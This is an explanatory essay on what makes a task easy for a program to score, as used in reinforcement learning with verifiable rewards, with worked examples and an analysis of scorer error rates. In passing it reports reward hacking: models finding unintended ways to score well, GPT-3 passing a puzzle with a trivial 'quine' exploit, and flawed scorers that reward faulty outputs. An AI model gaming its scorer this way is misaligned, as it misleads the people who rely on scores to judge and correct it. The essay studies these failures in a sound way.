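# Easy-to-verify tasks: what the definition requires and how to tell whether a task meets it

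## What the definition says and why anyone needs it

An easy-to-verify task is a problem whose answers a short computer program can score with little computation and without changing anything outside its own workspace. The term is used mostly in artificial intelligence, where developers want to know which skills they can train into a model by trial and error, and which they can measure without paying people to mark the results. Both depend on whether a program can do the marking. In conversation, people often shorten the term to "maths and code", which is misleading because much of mathematics doesn't meet the definition.

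A task is a problem statement together with a rule for what counts as an answer. "Find a whole number, other than 1 and 8,051, that divides 8,051" is a task. A candidate solution is any output offered as an answer, right or wrong, so 83, 85 and even a word are all candidates. A scorer is the program that takes a candidate and returns a score. In this example, it divides 8,051 by the candidate and checks the remainder, and 83 passes because the remainder is zero. Many papers call the scorer a verifier, a grader or a reward function.

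### Training and measuring with the same score

The label matters mainly because of a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A language model attempts the same problem several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random. A scorer marks each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with other problems. Nobody has to show the model a worked solution or read what it wrote.

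In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) the Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings of one large run of this sort. Its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question. For mathematics the scorer compared the final answer with a stored correct one; for programming it compiled the code and ran it against test cases. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, but the arithmetic below covers correctness alone.) A formula then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

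$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $A_i$, the "advantage", determines whether training makes that attempt more or less likely, and how strongly. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions a step and 16 attempts a question, or about 5.3 million scored attempts.

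The name RLVR is slightly older than DeepSeek's paper. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tülu 3* for the last stage of their recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. In the standard method at the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of two outputs they prefer, and a second neural network learns to predict those preferences. Its predictions are used as scores. Lambert and colleagues kept the training objective but replaced the second network with a program that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. They had just under 30,000 problems, half of them maths questions with stored answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter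 model stayed at 93.5%. They also acknowledged that others had trained on answer matching before them. The method still spread, and by December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes, was calling it the "de facto new major stage" of training, though Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, still found it mainly in maths and code.

A score is a training signal if it is used to change the model, and an evaluation signal if it is only used to measure the model. During DeepSeek's run, the model's single-try accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers used those scores to track how training was going, but the training algorithm never used them.

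In practice, training and evaluation are not quite separate. Lambert and colleagues saved copies of their 8-billion-parameter model during training and released the one that did best overall on two of their benchmarks, so those scores influenced the released model even though no algorithm trained on them. To find out how far such choices had fitted the model to particular tests, the team kept another set of evaluations and did not look at their scores during development.

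Training and evaluation both need a scorer that can run unattended, many times over, on outputs that nobody has read. The need is greater in training because there are far more outputs to score. A person who spent one minute on each of DeepSeek's 5.3 million attempts, working 2,000 hours a year, would take about 44 years. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, equates being able to verify solutions with being able to build a training environment. Evaluations can fall back on human markers. When METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked the public for evaluation tasks in *Bounty*, it listed automatic scoring as optional. But human marking has to be repeated for every new model, so people who build evaluations have a reason to prefer tasks that a program can score. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a 2026 essay, argues that existing evaluations include too few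 hard-to-score tasks and that their trends are misleading as a result.

### The definition

A task is easy to verify when a short program can score any candidate solution without using substantial resources and without side effects.

"Short program" means that one person can write down the full scoring rule and another can read it and see what it rewards. The scoring itself involves no human judgement.

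"Any candidate" includes gibberish and answers that would hang the machine, as well as correct answers and near misses, and the scorer has to handle them all. *Programming Puzzles* (Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues, 2021) presents 397 problems in which a short Python program is the entire task and the solver has to find an input that makes the program return "True". In one, the solver has to write code that evaluates to its own text. The only way to check a candidate is to run it, and it might run forever, so every puzzle has a time limit.

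"Substantial resources" covers computing time, money, equipment and waiting, all counted per candidate. The threshold for "substantial" depends on how many candidates there will be. A side effect is any lasting change outside the scorer's temporary workspace, such as sending an email. Writing a scratch file and then deleting it does not count.

A task can meet all of these conditions but one, and hard-to-verify tasks are accordingly a mixed lot. Choosing the best poem in a pile fails because nobody can write the program. Reading a poem costs next to nothing and harms no one, and a program can count lines or test rhymes, but no few lines of code separate a fine poem from a dull one that scans. Karpathy raised the same difficulty in 2024, in a passage that Willison reproduces, when he asked how anyone would give an objective reward for telling a joke or summarising an article. (His list also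 included rewriting Java code in Python, which looks out of place: a program can run both versions on the same inputs and compare what comes out.)

The task of improving a very large model's training recipe does not meet the definition, because scoring each proposed change takes a full training run and therefore too much computation. The scorer itself can be a short program that trains a model with the change, runs a fixed test and returns the result, all on isolated machines. For the largest Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning stage alone took 46 hours on 256 processors, or nearly 12,000 processor-hours. At DeepSeek's rate of 512 attempts a step, one step of training on this task would use about 6 million processor-hours.

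Finding the best dose of a drug by trying doses on people fails the definition's requirement on side effects, because each dose changes the patient. Real trials are also slow and expensive, but the task would still fail if the pill were cheap, a cheap blood test followed an hour later, and a one-line program turned the reading into a score. A learner that works by trial and error starts with many bad guesses, and nobody can return a patient to the starting state between them, so the task is not "resettable", as Karpathy uses the term in *Verifiability*.

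The definition does not depend on how hard the task is to solve. In one of the puzzles that Schuster and colleagues collected, the solver has to find a string that completes "Hello world", and in another, a factor of a 60-digit number. One line of code can check an answer to either. In a third, the solver has to find a loop other than the familiar one (4, 2, 1) in the Collatz process, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Most mathematicians believe that no other loop exists. If they are right, the puzzle has no solution, but it is still easy to verify because a program can reject every wrong candidate.

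The same goes for tasks that defeat a particular model. For example, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years, and remarks that the earliest attempts were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable. But if a short program can correctly give every one of those attempts a zero, the task may well meet the definition. It would still be useless for training the models that made them, because the advantage formula gives no information about how to update a model when all 16 scores are zero.

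### A worked example: the Golomb ruler

A Golomb ruler has marks at whole-number positions, placed so that no two pairs of marks lie the same distance apart. Radio engineers use such rulers to space antennas and to choose frequencies. The usual aim is to make the ruler as short as possible for a given number of marks. Take marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. Four marks make six pairs:

| Pair of marks | Distance |
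|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 3 |
| 1 and 6 | 5 |
| 4 and 6 | 2 |

All six distances differ, so this is a Golomb ruler, and its length is 6. Move the last mark to 5 and it stops being one, since 0 and 1 are now as far apart as 4 and 5. A scorer for rulers of three marks or more takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def score(marks, n):
    if len(marks) != n or any(type(m) is not int for m in marks):
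        return None              # wrong number of marks, or not whole numbers
    distances = [abs(a - b) for i, a in enumerate(marks) for b in marks[:i]]
    if len(set(distances)) < len(distances):
        return None              # some distance occurs twice
    return max(distances)        # the length: lower is better
```

The program returns the length of a candidate that follows the rules and nothing for one that breaks them. The score depends on the first check, which counts the marks and requires them to be whole numbers. Otherwise, a solver could win with a length of 3 by submitting only three marks, 0, 1, 3, or it could submit 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and keep scaling the marks down to shorten the length.

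The same lines work at any size. The best 28-mark ruler has length 585 and 28 × 27 / 2 = 378 distances, which an ordinary laptop checks in well under a millisecond.

Establishing that no 28-mark ruler is shorter took 3,199 days, or close to nine years. Distributed.net, a project that pools idle time on volunteers' computers, completed the search on 23 November 2022. The search did not discover the 585-length ruler, which Rokicki and Dogon already cite as known in *Possibly Optimal Golomb Rulers Calculated for 160 to 40,000 Marks*, written when the search had been going for less than two years. They say that algebraic constructions produce the best known rulers for every size above 16 marks, and that the project's searches, which began with 24 marks, had by then used thousands of processor-years. All five searches, from 24 marks to 28, confirmed the ruler that people already suspected was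 the shortest. The money and electricity went entirely on ruling out alternatives, and that work grows exponentially harder as the number of marks rises, according to *Project OGR*, the search's own page.

For four marks, a short argument shows that no ruler can be shorter than 6. The six distances between marks are different whole numbers, so the largest, which is the ruler's length, must be at least 6. For 28 marks, the same argument shows only that the length must be at least 378. Ruling out the lengths from 378 to 584 takes other arguments or brute-force search.

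### How the wording decides

"Find a 28-mark ruler shorter than 600" and "find the shortest 28-mark ruler you can", with the length as the score, are both easy to verify, because a ruler is compact evidence that a ruler of that length exists. "Prove that the 585 ruler is the shortest" is not easy to verify, at least as stated, because nobody has comparably compact evidence that no shorter ruler exists. A scorer that receives only the claim that 585 is the shortest can do little except repeat the search.

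The proof task becomes scorable if the candidate has to include a proof in a formal language, where a small program can check that each step follows from earlier ones. The scorer then reads the steps and doesn't have to search. Such a proof would be short for four marks, but for 28 it might amount to a record of the whole search, and just reading it could violate the condition on resources.

"Find the shortest 28-mark ruler" falls between these. Before November 2022, a program could check which of two candidates was shorter, but not whether a candidate was the shortest possible. Now it can, because its author can include the known answer, 585, which took other people nine years of computing to establish. Contest mathematics works in the same way. Kim points out in *rethinking verifiability* that its problems are verifiable because the scorer holds the correct answers, and that without them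 checking an answer becomes almost as hard as finding it. Schuster and colleagues faced this difficulty when they turned optimisation problems into puzzles. They replaced the task of finding the shortest path through a network with that of finding a path that beats a stated bound. To get the bound, they first wrote code to solve the problem themselves, and they kept that code from the solvers.

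## Can the scoring be written as a short program?

People can write a short scorer long before anyone has a solution. The mathematician John Conway offered $1,000 for settling a question about networks: can 99 points be joined so that any two joined points have exactly one neighbour in common, and any two unjoined points have exactly two? Nobody had found such a network when Schuster and colleagues added the problem to their collection as two lines of Python, but those two lines can recognise one whenever it turns up. (They can't score a proof that no such network exists, which would also settle the question.)

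A person can also read all of a short scorer, which matters because the scorer determines what counts as success, even if its author intended something else. Programming contests usually describe a problem in English and mark entries with hidden tests, and the two don't always agree. Under the rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contestant can claim that a problem is ambiguous, and if the judges agree, they send everyone a clarification. The puzzles of Schuster and colleagues don't need this procedure, because the scoring program is the problem statement and the solver sees it. If a puzzle's author makes a mistake, the puzzle has no solution or has an unexpected one, often trivial. Schuster and colleagues think that neither does much harm, since every solver faces the same puzzle. That is reasonable for ranking solvers, but not for someone who needs a solution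 to the problem the author meant to describe.

Someone can read a scorer and still not foresee what will pass it. In one puzzle mentioned earlier, the solver has to write code that evaluates to its own text. The scorer is a single line, `eval(quine) == quine`, where `quine` is the candidate. The researchers' own solution was 88 characters long, and the language model GPT-3 found a solution with only five. The word "quine" would work, because the scorer uses that word as the candidate's name and so evaluates it to the candidate itself. Anyone can work this out afterwards when the scorer is one line long, but probably nobody would if it were ten thousand.

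### Keeping the scorer short

Each puzzle is a function f that takes the candidate and sometimes other input data x. The example below performs the same check as Schuster and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks, one at a time, from one tower to another without ever putting a bigger disk on a smaller one.

```python
def f(moves, disks=8):
    towers = [list(range(disks, 0, -1)), [], []]    # all disks start on the first tower
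    for start, end in moves:
        disk = towers[start].pop()                  # lift the top disk
        if towers[end] and towers[end][-1] < disk:
            return False                            # it would land on a smaller disk
        towers[end].append(disk)
    return len(towers[2]) == disks                  # all disks must end on the last tower
```

Each tower is a list of disks from bottom to top, and a bigger number means a bigger disk. Python numbers the towers 0, 1 and 2, so the move (0, 2) takes the top disk of the first tower to the last one. A move from an empty tower crashes the program, which counts as a failure. The shortest solution has 255 moves. The function only carries out the moves and checks where the disks end up, and it contains no hint of how to find a solution.

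Schuster and colleagues measured a program's length by counting the nodes in its syntax tree, which are roughly its names, constants and operations. Their 397 functions average 79 nodes. The tutorial puzzles average 27 and the ICPC problems 304.

Some problems are this short because the researchers dropped everything except the reasoning. In one problem from the contest site Codeforces, a blind mole types with both hands one key out of place. The original text includes a story, two paragraphs about input and output formats, and an example. The puzzle version is a two-line function that shifts the candidate answer along the keyboard and compares the result with what the mole typed.

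Other problems needed rewording. Checking a prime factorization means testing whether each factor is prime, so the puzzle requires only a factor other than 1 and the number itself. A solver who can find one can repeat the process on the resulting factors until only primes remain. "How many?" questions were changed to require the whole list. One puzzle about perfect squares that contain all ten digits needs 174 entries, and to confirm that a list is complete, the scorer needs either the number 174 or a search of its own. For the guessing game Mastermind, the candidate is a complete winning strategy written as a tree, which a program can follow branch by branch.

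They left out "soft" tasks that involve everyday language, images or common sense. They also left out questions such as the probability of rolling a total of 350 with 100 dice, because it takes outside knowledge of probability theory. Though a bad puzzle, the dice question is still an easy-to-verify task, since a few lines of code can compute the probability exactly and compare it with the candidate answer. The task's author has to hide this code from the solver, who could otherwise run it to get the answer.

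The format is still in use, and models now write the scorers too. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) set 18 language models against one another in duels. In each round, one model wrote a puzzle and supplied a solution. If the solution failed, the opponent won the point. If it passed, the opponent had to find an input that worked or lose the point. There were 918 duels of 14 rounds each, so the models proposed nearly 13,000 puzzles. Running the functions settled every round, so no person had to mark answers, and the tournament cost about $2,400. Even strong models sometimes lost a round because they had solved their own puzzle incorrectly, which shows that writing a scorer can be much easier than having a solution.

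### Certificates and the class NP

This condition resembles an older idea in computer science, the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the instance. For example, "Does 8,051 have a factor other than 1 and itself?" is an instance of a problem in NP, and 83 is a certificate.

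Schuster and colleagues prove that deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that every other problem in NP can be translated into it. The proof that it belongs to NP relies on the time limit. An instance consists of the function f, the data x and a limit of t steps, with t written in unary, as a row of t marks. A limit of a billion steps therefore makes the instance at least a billion symbols long, so a check that takes a billion steps counts as quick for that length.

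Membership in NP is weak evidence that a task is easy to verify. It concerns how running time grows with the size of the instance, whereas the definition concerns how much computation the scorer needs on the candidates it receives. A check whose running time grows as the hundredth power of the instance length is still polynomial, but it is too slow to use. NP requires one checking program that works for every instance, but that program can be a million lines long. NP also guarantees evidence only for the answer "yes", so it doesn't guarantee any for the claim that no 28-mark Golomb ruler is shorter than 585.

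### A slow program and no program

A scorer can be short and still cost far too much to run. Take a logical formula such as "(a or b) and (not a or c)", where each letter stands for true or false. Of the eight ways to fill in the letters, four make the formula true. The task known as #SAT (pronounced "sharp SAT") is to find this number for any formula, and the scorer can be two lines long:

```python
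from itertools import product

def score(answer, formula, n):
    count = sum(formula(values) for values in product([False, True], repeat=n))
    return answer == count
```

Anyone who reads Python can see that this code is correct. But with 100 letters it would have to try 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion per second. Better counting methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast on every formula, or a compact certificate for the count.

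Suppose a shopper wants the best refrigerator, judged by what they will care about in the long run. Nobody knows how to write a program that scores refrigerators this way, so a faster computer wouldn't help, as it might with a moderately large #SAT problem. Even with a perfect simulation of the shopper, the programmer would still have to specify how to get the right answer out of it, because what people say they want and what they actually buy can both differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

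Schuster and colleagues write that soft challenges are not in NP. This is true but a little misleading, because NP is a class of formal problems and choosing a refrigerator hasn't been stated as one yet. If somebody wrote a quick-to-compute formula that gave each refrigerator its correct score, the task would become trivial. A program could go through the catalogue and pick the one with the highest score.

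Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, has a way of describing what is missing. A task has an input X and a target output Y, and its "reliability ceiling" is

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty that the input removes. If the input settles the output completely, the ceiling is 1. Otherwise the shortfall has two parts, one that further information could remove and a subjective one that no information could. For the refrigerator, the width of the kitchen and the shopper's budget belong to the removable part. How much a quiet motor matters compared with a handsome door probably doesn't, or not entirely.

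Majumdar calls a task "fully verifiable" when there is no shortfall, but this is not the same as being easy to verify. #SAT, for example, is fully verifiable because the formula determines the count. The definition is also somewhat circular when a task has many good answers. Many programs can meet the same specification, so the input doesn't determine the text of the output. Majumdar handles this by treating all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, which presupposes a scorer.

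A scorer's length and running time have to be separate conditions, even though they can be combined in one number. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) combines them to measure the difficulty of solving a task, which it defines as the logarithm of the number of computing steps it takes to find the best procedure by trying out procedures and verifying them. The idea comes from a search method by Leonid Levin, in which one extra bit of program length counts as much as a doubling of running time. That makes sense for a search through programs, because each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try. For scorers it gives absurd results, because the 40 trillion years of counting would add only about 100 bits, the equivalent of a dozen extra characters of code.

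### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking a solution is sometimes harder than finding one, although people often defend automatic scoring by saying that checking is easier. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can take an arbitrary program and always say correctly whether it stops. Scoring this task is harder than solving it because the scorer has to handle any program submitted, while a solver can choose one they understand.

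The natural reply is that nobody has to accept a candidate they can't verify. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall doesn't need a precise instrument, because they can ask for a taller pile if the height is borderline. Someone who asks for a program that stops can likewise reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, or require a proof that it does. A large number that is the product of exactly two primes is easy to make and very hard to recognise, but whoever made it can supply the two primes.

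This is good advice for delegating work, but it changes the task. "Write a program that stops" becomes "write a program that stops within a million steps", which a scorer can check for any candidate by running it for a million steps. If the author keeps the old wording and discards the doubtful cases anyway, the scorer will reject some good solutions. That may well be acceptable, but the author should know about it.

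The reply is weaker when the solver is trying to get past the scorer. Doubtful cases then no longer turn up by chance, and the dangerous ones may not look doubtful. Asking for evidence helps only with some claims. Somebody who reports a security hole in software can demonstrate the attack, and a program can often confirm that it worked. Finding a hole can therefore be an easy-to-verify task, but writing software without holes is not, because no number of demonstrated holes shows that none remain.

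The slogan is partly true of running time. For a yes-or-no question that a program can answer, checking never has to take longer than solving, because the checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. Kim points out that the order is reversed for program length. Adding a few lines that try every candidate until one passes turns a scorer into a solver. The search may take too long to be practical, but the shortest solver is never much longer than the shortest scorer. No similar addition turns a solver into a scorer, because a program that always produces one good answer contains no information about the others.

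In the puzzle collection, where the solutions were supposed to run in reasonable time, the scorers average 79 nodes and the sample solutions by Schuster and colleagues average 84. For the ICPC problems, the solutions are nearly twice as long as the scorers (569 nodes against 304), but for 164 problems based on a programming test called HumanEval, they are shorter (62 against 81). So we shouldn't expect a task to have a short scorer just because someone can do the task in a few lines.

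### What counts towards the length

The length of a program depends on what its language has built in. Schuster and colleagues wrote a puzzle about a factor of a 60-digit number in two lines of Python. They then ran the number through a converter that expresses factoring as a logical formula using only "and", "or" and "not". The resulting formula had 113,878 variables and 454,633 terms, because Python has division built in and the formula has to spell out the arithmetic. Changing the programming language provably changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. But that limit is of little use when the program is two lines long and the translator is thousands.

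So a scoring program is short only relative to some library, and we have to decide what belongs in that library. Four kinds of scorer show why this is difficult.

A scorer with an answer key consists of a line that compares the candidate with a stored answer, plus a list of answers. The list shouldn't count toward the scorer's length, because a reader can tell that the scorer rewards matching the answers without reading thousands of them. But, as with contest mathematics, the scorer can't exist before the answers do. Kim calls the key "privileged information", because nobody knows how to produce it from the question and the candidate alone. The opposite is "auxiliary information", which anyone can produce, such as a log of what a candidate program did when it ran. A scorer's length is informative only when one rule covers many questions. With a single question, the key is hardly distinguishable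 from the program, as in `return answer == 585`, which is about as short as a scorer can be. Hernández-Orallo makes a similar point about solvers, which can answer a small set of questions with a lookup table.

**A suite of 2,000 tests.** The loop that runs the tests is short, but the tests may be the only full statement of what the candidate program should do. It depends on where they came from. For a sorting routine, a few lines can generate 2,000 random lists and check that each comes back in order with the same contents, and a reader needs only those few lines. Suppose instead that people wrote the 2,000 tests by hand, to record how a payroll system should treat leap years, part-time staff and so on. Each test is then a small decision, and a reader who skips them doesn't know what the scorer rewards. At five lines a test, that is 10,000 lines, and all of them count. (Whether the tests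 are right is a separate matter.)

A proof checker can be anywhere from a few hundred lines to many thousands, but it is the same for every theorem and existed before the task. The rules of the logic are public, so another team can write a second checker and compare the results. The checker therefore counts as library code and doesn't add to the length of the scoring program. The statement of the theorem and any definitions written for it do add to the length, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. They may take one line for a fact about whole numbers and many pages for a recent result in geometry.

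A ten-line Python program can score an essay by sending it to a language model with an instruction to grade it out of ten, then turning the reply into a number. If the model's weights count towards the program's length, a scorer that uses a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with a few hundred bytes for the Tower of Hanoi scorer. But a strict count would also include the software that runs Python, which has hundreds of thousands of lines, and would therefore disqualify every scorer in this section. If the weights don't count, nearly every task passes, including judging poems and choosing refrigerators, so the label would no longer separate one task from another. The same ten lines would also reward different things whenever the developer updated the model.

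A component can stay in the library, without counting toward the program's length, if somebody could say what it should return without running it. Python qualifies, however big it is, because if two versions disagree about the remainder when 7 is divided by 3, one of them has a bug. Two language models can give an essay a 6 and an 8 without either having a bug, and no document defines the correct grade. The only full statement of what a model rewards is the model itself, so its weights have to count.

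The drawback is that the condition no longer measures only length, and some cases are borderline. For example, some scorers use a language model only to decide whether "one half" matches a stored answer of 0.5. The correct output is clear, so the model is closer to an imperfect calculator than to a judge of essays. It can arguably go in the library, provided that somebody measures how often it gets the comparison wrong.

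DeepSeek had to make this choice when it designed the scoring for R1-Zero, the model described earlier. It chose fixed rules over a neural network trained to score the reasoning, either by the final result or step by step. Its researchers had found that a neural scorer is prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, which means that the model being trained finds unintended ways to score well. Retraining the scorer would also have taken more computing and complicated the whole process. A rule that compares an answer with a stored one needs no retraining, and when it goes wrong, somebody can read it and find out why. DeepSeek still used learned scorers for R1, the later model, on general requests, where it wanted to capture human preferences and had no rule to apply.

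### Applying the condition

1. Write the scorer before looking at any solution. If that is impossible without the answer, the label can cover only questions that somebody has already answered.
2. List everything that the scorer calls. Leave out each component whose correct output somebody could state without running it, and count the rest, including the weights of any model that exercises judgement.
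3. Go through the data. Leave out stored answers to separate questions and inputs that a short program generated. Count handwritten tests and definitions if they are what says what the task is.
4. Give whatever remains to someone who hasn't seen the task, and ask them what would score well. There is no natural limit on the number of lines, but if they can't get through it in an afternoon, or if they describe a different task, the scorer isn't short enough.
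5. If the task fails, try rewording it. Ask for a solution that beats a stated bound instead of the best one, for a list instead of a count, or for a candidate together with evidence. Then check that the new task is still worth doing.

"Find the best refrigerator for me" fails at step 1, because the shopper has nothing to write down. "Find the cheapest refrigerator in this catalogue that is under 60 centimetres wide" can be scored in a line or two of code, though the shopper may not like the result.

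## Does a high score mean a good solution?

The definition of an easy-to-verify task asks for a program that scores candidates, but it doesn't say that the scores have to be right. A pass/fail scorer can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a bad solution that the scorer accepts, and a false fail is a good solution that it rejects. (Many papers call them false positives and false negatives.)

The Golomb ruler gives an example of both a false pass and a false fail. Without its first check, the scorer for four-mark rulers would falsely pass the three marks 0, 1, 3. If the scorer instead compared each candidate with the known answer 0, 1, 4, 6, it would falsely fail 0, 2, 5, 6, which is the same ruler read from the other end.

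### What a pass is worth

How far we can trust a pass depends on the solver as well as the scorer. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the scorer accepts, and b the false-fail rate, the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Correct attempts that pass then make up p(1 − b) of all attempts, and wrong attempts that pass make up (1 − p)a. The share of passes that are correct is

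$$\frac{p(1-b)}{p(1-b)+(1-p)a}$$

Take a scorer with a = 2% and b = 3%, and give it 10,000 attempts at each of three tasks:

| Share of attempts that are correct | Correct attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 100 | 98% |
| 5% | 485 | 190 | 72% |
| 0.5% | about 49 | 199 | 20% |

The error rates are the same in every row, but a pass becomes less trustworthy as the task gets harder, because fewer attempts are correct and more wrong ones might pass by mistake. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem.

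The false-fail rate hardly matters here, because the last figure would still be about 20% if the scorer never rejected a good solution. When only 0.5% of attempts are correct, the false-pass rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one in 1,850 wrong attempts, for 90% of the passes to be correct.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use automatic scoring to find solutions nobody has yet, because correct attempts are rarest on unsolved problems. The Golomb scorer avoids this because it checks every distance, so its false-pass rate is zero unless the code has a bug. A set of tests for a computer program checks only some of the inputs the program might receive, so some wrong programs can usually pass.

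Adding the two kinds of pass together gives the mean score:

$$m = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

A solver that is always wrong still scores a, and a perfect one scores only 1 − b. If we know both error rates, we can calculate the true share of correct attempts, p = (m − a)/(1 − a − b). This works well for easy tasks but badly for hard ones. In the last row of the table, the mean score is 2.475%. If we thought the false-pass rate was 2.2% when it was really 2%, we would calculate that 0.29% of attempts were correct instead of the true 0.5%. If we thought it was 2.5%, we would get a negative number.

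### Random errors in a training signal

Training depends on how much higher a correct attempt scores than a wrong one. On average, a correct attempt scores 1 − b and a wrong one scores a, so the difference is 1 − a − b, the same factor that multiplies p in the mean score. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J. If scoring errors are random and J is above zero, training still pushes the model towards correct attempts, but less strongly. At J = 0 the score contains no information about correctness, and below zero wrong attempts score higher on average than correct ones.

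In the earlier example of DeepSeek's formula, with 4 of 16 attempts correct and no scoring mistakes, the advantages of correct and wrong attempts were 2.31 apart. Suppose the scorer instead misjudges, at random, one in five correct attempts and one in five wrong ones. J is then 0.6, and in a large group with the same share of correct attempts, the average advantages are about 1.26 apart. Correct attempts still have the higher average advantage, but the signal is a bit more than half as strong.

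Experiments support this. *Rate or Fate?* describes training on programming tasks with errors added to the scores at controlled rates. Learning changed direction at J = 0, as predicted, and results on held-out problems followed the same pattern. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also treated the errors as random, with separate rates for false passes and false fails. They added two corrections for these errors to the training algorithm. Both improved the models' reasoning, whether the errors were artificial or came from real scorers, and one was more stable when errors were frequent. The team also used an "appeals" mechanism to estimate the false-fail rate during training.

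Real errors often depend on the attempt, unlike artificial errors, which researchers make independent of it. If a test suite doesn't include an empty list, it accepts every program whose only fault is to crash on empty lists. The false-pass rate may be 2% across all wrong attempts, but it is 100% for that fault. A program with the fault always gets a reward of 1, while a correct program gets 1 − b on average, so training doesn't remove the fault and may slightly favour it. J is well above zero on average, but zero or negative for this fault.

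Hard questions make this worse. A group of 16 wrong attempts should have no effect on the model. But with a false-pass rate of 2% and independent errors, at least one of them has a 28% chance of passing, and a lone pass gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each correct attempt got in the earlier example. If the errors are random, the resulting updates to the model point in unrelated directions and largely cancel over many questions, but they add up if the same mistake passes every time.

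So the reassuring formula depends on an assumption that somebody has to check. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on scorer errors in training, cites one study on whether errors are independent within a group of attempts and another on false passes that arise naturally. (What happens once a model learns to seek such errors out is the subject of a later section.)

### Estimating the error rates

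Reading a scorer's code can reveal particular mistakes, but it doesn't give either error rate. For that, somebody has to run the scorer on candidates whose correctness they know by other means. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, set out a procedure for doing this. Their main aim was to have language models write scorers, and they needed to know which existing scorers they could trust as a standard. For a task that comes with a reference solution, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

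1. Run the reference solution, which must pass, and an empty attempt, which must fail.
2. Make near-misses by removing one step from the reference solution or moving one value to a neighbouring one. These must fail.
3. Make harmless variants, for example by adding a step that looks something up and changes nothing. These must pass.
4. Delete one check from the scorer and see whether any candidate now gets a different verdict. If none does, the candidates aren't testing that check.
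5. Run everything three times. No verdict may change.
6. Examine by hand every candidate that got an unexpected verdict, and decide whether the candidate or the scorer is at fault.

The last step takes the most work, and the results can be badly misleading without it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an AI agent does by typing commands into a computer, Zhang and colleagues made 133 damaged candidates from the reference solutions to 33 tasks. The official tests accepted 44 of them, but 34 of those still met every requirement, leaving 10 false passes. In some of the 34, the damage had only removed a line that printed a message. If the 89 rejected candidates were all wrong, the false-pass rate was 10 out of 99, or about 10%. Counting all 44 accepted candidates as false passes would have given a rate of one third.

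Most of the mistakes the team found in official scorers were false passes. τ²-bench has tasks in which an agent serves a simulated airline or bank customer and can change records in a database. Of 146 scorers, 89 judged every candidate correctly. Another 33 rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average they rejected only 53% of the near-misses. In the remaining 24 tasks, the agent was supposed to leave the database unchanged, and an agent that did nothing got full marks on 23 of them. None of the 146 scorers rejected a harmless variant.

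On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the team removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solution. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks, even though Zhang and colleagues considered these hand-written scorers the strongest they examined. In Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work, one scorer compared five totals from a table of transactions and never checked which customer each transaction belonged to. A candidate that assigned them all to "unknown customer" got full marks. Of 158 suspected defects in that benchmark that survived an attempt to refute them, 91 made the scorer too lenient and 29 made it too strict. (The rest were omissions, crashes and inconsistencies.)

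The scorers that language models wrote had the opposite fault. On Terminal-Bench, those produced by Zhang and colleagues' own system rejected 97% of the empty attempts but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A model that has seen no solution may guess at details that the task leaves open and require them, whereas a person who already has a solution in mind can easily forget how else an attempt might go wrong. The kind of error to look for first therefore depends on whether a person or a model wrote the scorer.

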